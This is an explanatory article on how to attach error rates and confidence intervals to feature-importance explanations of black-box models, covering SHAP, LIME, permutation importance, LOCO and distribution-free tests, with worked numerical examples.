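# Statistical guarantees for explanations of black-box models

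## Why do explanations of black-box models need error rates?

A black-box model is a predictive model that people use only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, because its workings are secret or too complicated to follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. It usually consists of feature importances, which are numbers measuring how much a prediction, or the accuracy of predictions, depends on each input variable (*feature*). Software nearly always estimates these numbers from a limited sample of data or of queries to the model, so they can be wrong. A statistical guarantee for an explanation is a proved limit on how often, or by how much, these estimates are wrong.

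*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) gives the example of an oncologist whose software recommends a treatment from a tumour's sequencing data. The software also lists genes that supposedly explain the recommendation, and the oncologist looks them up in the research literature. But many genes are correlated with one another, and an explanation method that ignores this can list genes that played no part in the prediction. The oncologist may then decide that the model is wrong about the patient, or believe that it found cancer-driving genes that it doesn't actually use. Some wrong entries are probably unavoidable, but without an error rate the oncologist can't tell whether to expect one in twenty or one in two.

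### Three ways to score a feature

*Permutation importance* describes a model as a whole. To calculate it for one gene, we take data the model did not train on, shuffle that gene's column so that each patient receives somebody else's value, and record how much the model's average error rises.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction. It generates random variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

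*SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also explains one prediction, by a rule that game theorists devised for dividing a payoff among players. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the patient's values and all others take values from a background dataset. With $d$ features in total, the score of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the sets it could join:

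$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

A model with two genes might output 0.5 when neither is known, 0.7 with gene A alone, 0.6 with gene B alone and 0.9 with both. Gene A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25. Gene B's score is 0.15, and the two scores add up to the whole rise of 0.4. Twenty genes form about a million sets, and with more genes the exact sum soon becomes impractical, so software uses a random sample of the sets. KernelSHAP, a widely used version, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does. According to *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), the main difference is the choice of weights.

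### How much the scores move

The simplest check on an explanation is to compute it twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the input fixed and repeated SHAP five times, each time with a fresh background sample of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. For a neural network on a credit dataset of 45,000 records, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. The results probably differ because scores on the larger dataset are close together, so small fluctuations reorder them.

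German Credit, one of the two more stable datasets, is a standard collection of about 1,000 loan applications. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) formally tested SHAP rankings on the same data. For more than a quarter of the applicants they examined, they could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level. The two results are compatible because the models and sampling schemes differed, and a ranking can look steady on average while a sizeable minority of applicants have a near-tie for the top feature. LIME has the same problem. Slack's team show a case from COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk records, in which the importances from 100 random variations of an input contradicted those from 2,000.

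More computing reduces this kind of noise, but not the variation that comes from the model. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained models to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by surface. They then retrained each model on fresh splits of the data and compared the top five SHAP features. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. It averaged 0.76 and 0.80 for two tree-based models but 0.38 for a small neural network, so two of the network's lists typically shared fewer than three features. The overlap between different kinds of model was 0.44, even though their accuracies were all within four percentage points of each other.

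The SHAP scores described each model reasonably well, but the models themselves differed. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced a model's top five SHAP features with average values, its predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Accuracy doesn't identify the model with the dependable explanation either. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeated the training split 100 times on each of a wide range of datasets and found no general association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its importance ranking.

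An explanation can also depend on the choice of method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The extent of disagreement varies widely. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90, while on news text most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words at the same rank. In 86% of responses to the paper's separate survey, practitioners either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

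An explanation method can give similar results on every run and still be wrong, because the spread between reruns doesn't reveal an error they all share. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with a compact summary of the data, the reruns agreed far better with one another. But on the large credit dataset, with a decision tree, 89% of those explanations differed noticeably from a reference that used all the training data, compared with 6% when they used random rows. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated data in which only the first of three features mattered and the second closely tracked it. They refitted a linear model on 100 subsamples, and the refits consistently understated the importance of the first feature.

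### Intervals, tests and lists

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic that summarizes a complicated function, as an average summarizes a column of numbers. Statisticians have standard methods for attaching error rates to such summaries, and every guarantee for explanations builds on these methods.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much its model's error would rise, on average over all the patients it might ever see, if it replaced each patient's value for one gene with a random value from a reference group. That average is the *target quantity*. The hospital cannot compute it, but it can measure the rise for 400 patients. If those rises average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is $0.2/\sqrt{400}=0.01$, and the usual 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors each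 way, from 0.01 to 0.05. The 95% is the interval's *coverage*, which means that if the hospital drew many samples of 400 patients and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target. Coverage describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular interval contains the target. Bayesian *credible intervals*, which Slack and colleagues attach to LIME and SHAP scores, do have that more natural interpretation, but they require a full probability model for the scores and their errors.

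A test answers a yes-or-no question. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, for instance that the gene makes no difference, and computes a *p-value*, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who reports a gene whenever p is below 0.05 will wrongly report at most 5% of the genes that make no difference. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value does not imply a large effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME explanations change when an analyst groups numerical features into bins. Nearly every test on its 120 paired cases was significant, but the top of the ranking never changed. A test's *power* is its probability of detecting an effect that exists.

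When researchers run many tests, most of the resulting findings can be false even if each test has a low error rate. This problem is called *multiple testing*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 genes matter, and each gene is tested at the 5% level with 80% power. On average, the tests find 40 of the 50 but also report 47 or 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the reported genes are false findings. In a famous 2009 demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in them. They deliberately did not correct for the number of regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights, which can't have learned anything. Uncorrected tests on its internal activity during 300 sentences from film reviews still found components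 that correlated with whether a review was favourable.

Two kinds of correction are common. The stricter one limits the probability of any false finding, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but it greatly reduces power. The other limits the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of false findings in the list. The standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k/m$ times the chosen rate, and reports the first $k$ features. This controls the FDR when the tests are independent and under many forms of positive dependence. With the FDR held at 10%, the oncologist could expect about one gene in ten on the list to be wrong, averaged over many such lists. Burns and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP have no setting for this rate.

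Features that score highest in a sample do so partly by chance, so their scores tend to be too high, and measuring importance on the model's own training data makes this bias worse. *Sample splitting* avoids the problem by training the model on one part of the data and measuring importance on the other. Much of the field also depends on splitting because it allows the trained model to be treated as a fixed function when analysing the second part, however complex the training was. Elementary results about independent measurements therefore apply to a neural network as well as to a straight line. *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Allen, 2025) lists two drawbacks: splitting loses power because neither step uses all the data, and the answer depends on how the data happened to be split.

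### What a guarantee has to state

"This explanation is 95% reliable" has no meaning until its author specifies the target quantity, what is random, which error the 95% refers to, and what the proof assumes. Three guarantees for explanations differ widely on these points, even though their levels sound the same.

| Guarantee | Target quantity | What is random | Error under control | Main assumptions |
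|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and Hooker, SHAP ranks | The exact ranking for one model and one input | The sampled feature sets | Any wrong rank among those reported as verified | Independent, normally distributed scores with known variance |
| Slack and colleagues, credible intervals | The coefficients of a local linear fit to one model | The coefficients themselves, given the sampled variations | The coefficient lies outside the interval | Normal errors and a prior distribution |
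| Marx and colleagues, confidence sets | The explanation of the true model behind the data | The training data | The set misses that explanation | The model class contains the truth and is simple enough for training error to track real error |

The first two concern a model that already exists, and more queries to it can make the remaining uncertainty as small as anyone likes. The third concerns the world, and querying the hospital's model can't settle it because the model may itself be wrong. It is easy to confuse a claim about the model with a claim about the world. This is one of the failures that *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes from ordinary estimation error, because the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. An error rate can't correct this mistake, but an author who has to write down which quantity is being estimated is more likely to notice it.

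Guarantees also differ in how much they assume. The best are *finite-sample* and *distribution-free*, meaning that they hold at the actual sample size and for every data distribution, except perhaps those ruled out by a mild, stated condition. A small case is easy to prove. Suppose we measure, for each of six new patients, how much the model's error grows without the gene, and take the interval from the smallest of the six numbers to the largest. The interval can miss the population median only if all six numbers fall on the same side of it. Each number lies above the median with probability at most one half, and likewise below, so the chance of a miss is at most $2\times(1/2)^6 = 1/32$, or about 3%. Coverage is therefore at least 31/32, or about 96.9%, for any model and any distribution, provided the patients are independent draws from one population.

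The hospital's interval of two standard errors has a lower grade of guarantee because it is *asymptotic*. It relies on averages becoming normally distributed in large samples, so its coverage is exactly 95% only in the limit. This need not be a serious weakness. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedures rest partly on the same approximation, and their error rates stayed within the promised level in all 60 settings tested across five datasets. But a user can't tell from the theorem whether 400 patients are enough.

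A third grade of guarantee is exact at any sample size if the user knows how the features are distributed. Under this *model-X assumption*, the user can state the distribution of one gene's level given the levels of all the others, while the relation between genes and outcome may be anything. The tests that Burns and colleagues propose have a similar requirement, since the user must be able to draw plausible replacement values for a feature given the rest. Users may accept this condition when features are correlated, as the oncologist's genes are. The oncologist needs to know what a gene adds once the others are known, and shuffling its values as if it were unrelated to them does not show this.

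### The case for assuming little

Explanations of black-box models need their own error rates because the textbook error bars for regression coefficients depend on a model form assumed in advance, such as a straight line plus noise. Barber (2020) notes in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that the results become invalid if the assumed form does not hold. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) adds that an analyst who cannot verify the assumptions has no grounds for confidence in the interval. People use a black box because they do not know the form of the relationship, which the textbook error bar requires them to assume.

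When a regression assumes the wrong shape, more data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose that very low and very high levels of a gene are equally bad for patients, and that patients are spread evenly on both sides of the middle. A straight-line regression then has a true slope of zero, and its confidence interval narrows around zero as patients are added. With 100 patients, the analyst is unsure whether the gene matters, but with 100,000 the analyst is wrongly certain that it does not. A statistician could spot the curve and add a term for it if there were one gene to inspect, but with thousands of genes that may act in combination, nobody has a list of terms to try. Allen therefore wants the field to develop confidence intervals that hold for any trained model, without assumptions about the form of the data.

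Weak assumptions may support only weak conclusions. An interval that must be valid for every possible distribution has to allow for the strangest ones, so it may be too wide to use even when the real data are well behaved. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that their most general method tends to produce wider sets than its Bayesian alternatives. Barber proved a much stricter limit for one natural target, the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for an individual with given features. If that probability is one half for everybody and no two individuals have identical features, a distribution-free 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much data the analyst collects.

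The usefulness of a distribution-free guarantee depends heavily on the quantity being estimated. The six-patient interval for the median is wide because the sample is so small. With 6,000 patients, the same kind of counting would normally give a narrow interval without further assumptions. The median describes a whole population, so every new patient adds information about it, whereas Barber's target concerns one combination of features that the data may never contain again.

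## What quantity should the guarantee be about?

"The importance of this gene" is too vague to be a target quantity. The analyst has to decide whether the number describes one trained model, the procedure that trained it, or the population the data came from, and what it means to remove the gene. These choices can change the answer by a factor of ten on the same data.

### One model, one training procedure or the population

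Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants with low credit scores, although income actually determines whether people repay. An applicant who wants to know why the model rejected them should hear about the credit score. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) contrasts this case with a researcher looking for racial bias in the data. The model may ignore race and use neighbourhood instead. An explanation of the model then gives race a score of zero, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the data contain no bias.

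Molnar, Freiesleben and König define three versions of permutation importance, each with a different target. The *model* version describes one fixed, trained model. The *learner* version averages over the models that the same training procedure would produce from different training samples. The *population* version applies the calculation to the true regression function, which is the average outcome for cases with the same features.

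An example with two features shows how much these targets can differ. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Let the outcome be $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and is independent of both features. The best predictor is $f(x) = x_1$, with a mean squared error of 1. The predictions of a second model, $g(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, differ from those of $f$ by $0.5(X_1 - X_2)$, which has a variance of 0.05, so the error of $g$ is 1.05. A test set of 100 cases would usually be too small to show which model is better. Training procedures that penalize large weights often spread weight over correlated features, as $g$ does.

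If an analyst shuffles $X_2$, each case gets an unrelated value $X_2'$, and the prediction error of $g$ becomes $0.5X_1 - 0.5X_2' + \varepsilon$. This error has variance 1.5, so the mean squared error rises by 0.45. With 10,000 test cases, a 95% interval for this rise would typically run from about 0.42 to 0.48.

That interval is valid for $g$. But suppose the training procedure produces $f$ and $g$ equally often, depending on the training sample. Shuffling $X_2$ does not increase the error of $f$, so the procedure's average importance for $X_2$ is 0.225, well outside the interval. The population value is 0, because the true regression function is $x_1$ and does not involve $X_2$. More test data would only narrow the interval around 0.45.

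Shuffling can also make an important feature look unimportant. The model $0.9x_2$ has an error of 1.19 and does not use $X_1$, so shuffling $X_1$ does not change the error, even though $X_1$ is the feature that matters in the population. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, warn that this can happen when an algorithm barely uses a valuable feature. They define a feature's importance as the accuracy that the best possible predictor loses when it can no longer use the feature, which does not depend on any trained model.

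Molnar and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with data on 918 heart patients. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts heart disease slightly better than logistic regression, and chest-pain type and cholesterol are among its most important features. An interval computed from the test patients alone treats this forest as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much another forest might differ. To cover the training procedure, the researcher has to refit the model on other samples. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) draws the same distinction for Shapley values. Refitting still doesn't guarantee an answer about the population, because a procedure that always produced $g$ would give the same 0.45 on every refit.

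### Four ways to remove a feature

Most trained models cannot run with a column missing, so the analyst must fill the column with other values or train another model. De Marchi and colleagues describe the main options, and the model $f = x_1$ shows how they differ.

Shuffling replaces $X_1$ with an independent value $X_1'$. The error becomes $X_1 - X_1' + \varepsilon$, with variance 3, so the rise is 2. An analyst can instead *redraw* $X_1$ from its distribution among cases with the same $X_2$. That distribution has variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The difference between two independent draws from it has variance 0.38, so the rise is 0.38.

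Refitting the model without the feature gives LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out), for which statisticians have developed distribution-free intervals. The best predictor from $X_2$ alone is $0.9X_2$, and its difference from $X_1$ has variance 0.19, so the error rises by 0.19. Finally, the analyst can replace $X_1$ with a fixed baseline, such as its mean of 0. The model then predicts 0 for everyone and its error rises by 1. With a baseline of $c$ the rise is $1 + c^2$, so a baseline two standard deviations from the mean raises the error by 5.

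| Way of removing the feature | $X_1$ in $f$ | $X_2$ in $f$ | $X_1$ in $g$ | $X_2$ in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Redraw given the other feature | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Replace by the mean | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Refit the best predictor without it | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The last row compares the best predictors with and without the feature, so it is the same for both models.

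Some of these differences are only matters of scale. For any random quantity, the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, use this fact to prove that redrawing a feature raises the squared error exactly twice as much as refitting without it when the model is the best possible predictor. They therefore define "conditional permutation importance" as half the redraw score, which gives 0.19 for $X_1$ where other papers would report 0.38. The factor of two does not hold for every model. In $g$, redrawing $X_1$ happens to raise the error by 0.19.

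The quantity that shuffling estimates is similarly ambiguous. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) defines it by averaging the model's predictions over all the replacement values before computing the error, which gives 1 rather than 2 for $X_1$ in $f$. An interval for one of these numbers would usually miss the other, although both papers could call their quantity permutation importance.

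Other differences are not just a matter of scale. The model $g$ uses $X_2$, so shuffling and the mean baseline both give $X_2$ a positive score, but redrawing gives it zero. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about the outcome $Y$. A fresh $X_2$ drawn given $X_1$ therefore has the same relation to $X_1$ and $Y$ as the original, and redrawing cannot change any model's average error. De Marchi and colleagues argue that any method that only alters the inputs will give a positive score to every feature the model uses, and that only refitting is sure to pick out the features that matter in the population. The example contradicts this for redraws from the exact conditional distribution. In practice the analyst usually has to estimate that distribution, which makes the score only approximately zero.

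Shuffling and redrawing are also the two ends of a scale. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, includes *relative* feature importance, where the analyst chooses which other features to condition the redraw on. Conditioning on none of them amounts to shuffling, and conditioning on all of them gives the full redraw.

### Shuffling creates inputs the model never saw

Hooker and colleagues point out that if an analyst shuffles pregnancy status in a model that also uses sex, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In the two-feature example, shuffling produces combinations that are very unusual, though not impossible. The features differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of real cases and about 34% of shuffled ones. The mean squared difference between the models $f$ and $g$ is 0.05 on real cases and 0.5 on shuffled cases, where the training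 data did little to constrain either model.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) show what a random forest does in such regions in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They drew 200 points with two features correlated at about 0.9, made the outcome depend only on the first, and trained a forest. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed the first feature. In the empty corners, each tree predicted an average from one end of the data or the other, so the forest's predictions also varied with the second feature. Shuffling the second feature moves many points into those corners, which makes that feature look important.

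Shuffling correlated features can change how features rank by importance. In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 observations, two correlated features had the same coefficient as three independent ones. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order because their slopes stay the same in regions without data. In the same paper, Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the forest's default shuffling score but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest.

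Whether this counts as an error depends on the target. The value 0.45 is exactly right as a description of how $g$ responds to shuffling. Hooker and colleagues call this a "model audit", but they want to learn about the true regression function from the trained model, and for that purpose the forest's behaviour in the corners is bias. Molnar and colleagues add that the population value may not exist, because the average outcome among pregnant men is undefined. For its results on shuffling, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) therefore assumes that the population contains the combinations that shuffling creates, an assumption that redrawing does not need.

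A feature can have a positive shuffle score even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that the score can be positive solely because shuffling breaks the link between features. For example, suppose two identical features have variance 1, the outcome is pure noise, and the model is $x_1 - x_2$. The model outputs 0 for every real case, which is the best possible prediction, yet shuffling either feature raises its error by 2. *TRIP* (2025) is a test for shuffle scores that dependence between features may have inflated. On a set of wine measurements, its p-values were much lower for the features whose shuffle scores most exceeded their conditional scores.

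### Refitting hides features that have substitutes

Hooker and colleagues recommend redrawing, refitting or ideally both, because neither forces the model to predict far from its data. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to what refitting measures. In a linear model with two features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the LOCO score of feature $j$ is

$$\psi_j = \beta_j^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

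where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. The score of $X_1$ is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, about 0.02 at 0.99, and zero when the features are identical, although the formula $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ never changes. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this *correlation distortion*. They accept that the zero is technically correct, since dropping a duplicate costs no accuracy, but expect many users to read it as a sign that the outcome does not depend on the feature.

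Both readings are useful. A hospital that wants to stop paying for one of two nearly identical blood tests needs the LOCO score, which correctly shows that it can drop either one. But two scores of zero would mislead a biologist who wants to know whether the substance in the blood matters at all, because dropping both tests would raise the hospital's error by the full 1.

Shapley values divide the credit among correlated features, but this does not solve the problem. The version that Verdinelli and Wasserman examine describes the population and averages LOCO scores, whereas SHAP averages changes in one model's output. In the example, $X_1$ explains a variance of 1 by itself and adds 0.19 after $X_2$, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.595. $X_2$ explains 0.81 by itself and adds nothing after $X_1$, so its value is 0.405, even though it does not appear in the formula for the outcome. A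 feature that does matter can also receive very little credit, since each of a hundred identical copies would receive a hundredth of the total. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take far more computation than LOCO and offer little beyond it.

Their objection rests on their proposal that an importance score should not depend on how the features are correlated, and that in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) replies that independence from correlation is not always desirable, because it depends on what the user wants importance to capture. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives the same contrast between shuffling and LOCO but declines to choose between them. Statistically, this seems right, because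 the hospital and the biologist have different questions and no theorem can make one number suitable for both.

### The repairs and what they cost

The repairs to shuffling keep the new inputs close to the real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) first convert each feature to a normal scale according to the rank of its values. They then predict a converted feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. The new points follow the original distribution exactly if the converted features are jointly normal, an assumption called a *Gaussian copula*. The method can fail when one feature is roughly the square of another, because no conversion of the separate features makes such a pair jointly normal. The repaired score is a redraw score, so it also shrinks when a feature has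 substitutes.

Hooker and colleagues consider it close to a gold standard to redraw the feature's values and then train a new model on the altered data. This requires a model of the feature and a second model of the outcome.

For LOCO, the simplest repair is to divide the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the example this gives $0.19/0.19 = 1$, the squared coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend this *normalized LOCO*, but it fully removes the effect of correlation only in linear models, and with identical features it becomes zero divided by zero. It can also be difficult to estimate. In their simulation with 21 features, estimates from standard random forests fell further below the true value as the correlation rose. Verdinelli and Wasserman corrected this by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on the residuals.

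*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) introduces *decorrelated LOCO*, the value that LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others and everything else stayed the same. This removes the distortion from correlation, but to calculate the score the analyst must know the regression function for combinations of features that rarely occur, so the extrapolation problem returns. In one simulation, the outcome was five times one feature plus noise, and a second feature was about three times the square of the first. The decorrelated score for the first feature was much too low because many of the required combinations had almost no data. Ordinary confidence intervals for decorrelated LOCO also do not have their stated coverage. Verdinelli and Wasserman advise reading them as *variability intervals*, which cover the average of the estimates over repeated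 samples even if that average differs from the true value.

An analyst can also score correlated features as a group. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature and adding the most closely related features one at a time, refitting the model without the group at each step. In the example, the LOCO score rises from 0.19 for $X_1$ alone to 1 for the pair. This calculation involves no extrapolation, but the analyst can no longer say which of the two features is responsible.

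Du and colleagues propose *disentangled feature importance* to give correlated features individual scores without either problem. The method first converts the features into the same number of independent hidden variables. It then measures the importance of each hidden variable, which is straightforward because independent variables cannot substitute for one another. Finally, it passes this importance back to the original features according to how strongly each feature changes with each hidden variable.

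For linear models with normal features, the method reproduces an older formula for dividing up the explained variance. In the two-feature example, the formula gives 0.595 to $X_1$ and 0.405 to $X_2$, exactly the Shapley values. $X_2$ has a positive score because it carries much of the same signal as $X_1$, even though a predictor that already has $X_1$ doesn't need it. Du and colleagues say that a high score does not make a feature indispensable.

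The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the hidden variables. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical. If a single hidden variable represents both, as in one of the paper's examples, each feature receives the full score of 1. The older formula splits the signal evenly between two hidden variables, so each feature receives 0.5. Du and colleagues therefore describe their method as a family of target quantities, and an interval for one quantity need not contain another. The intervals are asymptotic and require the estimates of the regression function and of the conversion to improve quickly enough as the data grow.

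### Importance is not a causal effect

All these numbers depend only on the model and on the joint distribution of the features and the outcome. Different causal mechanisms can produce the same distribution, and therefore the same numbers for a given model. In the example, $X_1$ might be the level of a protein that makes a tumour grow, and $Y$ the tumour's size. Raising $X_1$ by one unit would raise $Y$ by one unit. But the tumour might instead produce the protein, so that $X_1$ equals $Y/2$ plus noise with variance 0.5. The variances and correlations are identical in both cases, and so is every number in the table above. A drug that blocked the protein would shrink the tumour in the first case but have no effect on it in the second.

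A feature with zero importance can still have a causal effect. Suppose $X_2$ is a gene that controls the protein $X_1$, which makes the tumour grow. Raising $X_2$ by one unit raises $X_1$, and therefore $Y$, by 0.9 on average. Yet redrawing and refitting both give $X_2$ a score of zero, because the gene adds no information about the tumour once the protein is known. Someone using these scores to find a gene to target with a drug would discard a good candidate.

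Reading an importance score as the effect of an intervention requires assumptions from outside the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman single out the assumption of no *unmeasured confounding*, which means that no unrecorded factor influences both the feature and the outcome. The analyst also needs to know which features cause the outcome, which result from it, and which lie on the path between a cause and the outcome. A randomized experiment can supply some of this knowledge, but a larger sample of the same observational data cannot.

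The model itself is an exception, because an analyst can intervene on its inputs directly. The bank can enter a higher credit score for an applicant, leave everything else unchanged, and see exactly how the decision changes. The bank does not learn from this whether a higher score would make the applicant more likely to repay.

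## How can dropping or masking a feature give a distribution-free interval?

Dropping a feature means training a second model without it, while masking means keeping the model and replacing the feature with a fixed value. Both methods give the change in prediction error for each held-out case. These changes yield an interval for their median or mean that holds for any model and almost any data distribution.

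### Training the model twice

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, introduced LOCO together with its intervals. Suppose the hospital wants to know what a gene adds to its predictions. It splits its patients at random into two halves. On the first half it trains a model $\hat\mu$ with all the features, then repeats the training without the gene to get a second model $\hat\mu_{-j}$. For each patient in the second half, with features $X$ and outcome $Y$, it computes the difference between the two errors:

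$$\Delta_j = |Y-\hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y-\hat\mu(X)|$$

If the outcome is 10 and the models predict 13 without the gene and 9 with it, the difference in absolute error is $3-1=2$. Some differences will be negative even for a useful gene, because the worse model is sometimes closer by luck.

The hospital can train its models however it likes, as long as it keeps the second half of the data untouched until both models are final. In *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2018) prove their guarantees for all training procedures at once, because in practice analysts plot the data, remove outliers and try several models before settling on one.

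The differences are then independent draws from a single distribution of unknown shape. As in the six-patient example, each difference falls above the median with probability one half, so the number above the median is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. The models affect where the median lies but not the distribution of this count, so the hospital can use the *sign test* without knowing anything about them. To test whether the median is zero or less, the hospital counts the positive differences. If 65 out of 100 are positive, the p-value is the probability of at least 65 heads in 100 tosses, about 0.002.

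The same counting gives an interval. The hospital sorts the 100 differences and takes everything from the 40th to the 61st. This interval lies wholly above the median only if at most 39 differences fall at or below it, and 100 tosses give at most 39 heads with probability 0.0176. The interval is equally likely to lie wholly below the median, so its coverage is

$$1-2\sum_{k=0}^{39}\binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}}\approx 0.965.$$

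The slightly narrower interval from the 41st value to the 60th would cover the median only 94.3% of the time. Neither figure depends on the sample being large, and a few enormous errors would not distort the interval, because only the order of the values matters.

Lei and colleagues also suggest the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. It often has more power, but it requires the differences to be symmetrically distributed. LOCO differences can easily be lopsided, for example when a feature greatly improves the predictions for a few patients.

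### The mean, and what it costs

The median can miss such a feature. Suppose one patient in ten has a mutation that changes how the disease develops. Dropping the mutation from the model's features raises the error by 1 for these patients and lowers it by 0.01 for the rest, for whom the mutation only added noise. The median difference is then −0.01, and more data will only make the hospital more certain that it is negative. The interval is correct, but a doctor who concludes from it that the mutation is useless will be wrong about one patient in ten.

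The mean difference is 0.091, so the mean does reflect the mutation. Lei and colleagues give the mean an interval of about two standard errors each way, using the normal approximation. The approximation's accuracy does not depend on the number of features, because each patient contributes one number per feature tested. But the approximation is asymptotic, and an interval that is valid in finite samples requires a limit on the errors.

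Suppose every error lies between 0 and 1, so that the differences lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma limits how much such a variable can spread around its mean $\theta$. For every number $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{s(\Delta-\theta)}\le e^{s^2/2}.$$

For the average $\bar\Delta$ of $n$ independent differences, multiplying these bounds and applying Markov's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\bar\Delta-\theta\ge t)\le e^{ns^2/2-nst}.$$

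The right-hand side is smallest at $s=t$, where it equals $e^{-nt^2/2}$. The average can err in two directions, so the hospital doubles this, sets the result equal to the allowed error rate $\alpha$ and solves for the half-width of the interval:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 patients and $\alpha=0.05$, the half-width is 0.086. If the average difference for the mutation were 0.091, the interval would run from 0.005 to 0.177 and just exclude zero.

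Hoeffding's interval is wide because it has to allow for the worst case, in which half the differences are −1 and half are 1. With 1,000 patients, its half-width is 0.086, while the normal approximation gives 0.012 if the standard deviation is 0.2. The hospital that measured an average rise of 0.03 in 400 patients had a normal interval from 0.01 to 0.05, but its Hoeffding interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.17. Testing many features adds relatively little to the width, since the number of features enters the formula only through its logarithm. Testing 500 features at once with 1,000 patients increases the half-width from 0.086 to 0.141.

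When a model only predicts yes or no, this is usually the interval to use. Each prediction is right or wrong, so every difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the median is zero unless the feature decides the answer in at least half of all cases. If errors have no natural limit, the analyst can cap them, which slightly changes the quantity being estimated. Rinaldo and colleagues cap the model's predictions and assume the outcomes are bounded. Without a limit, a very small share of enormous errors could determine the mean but never appear in the sample.

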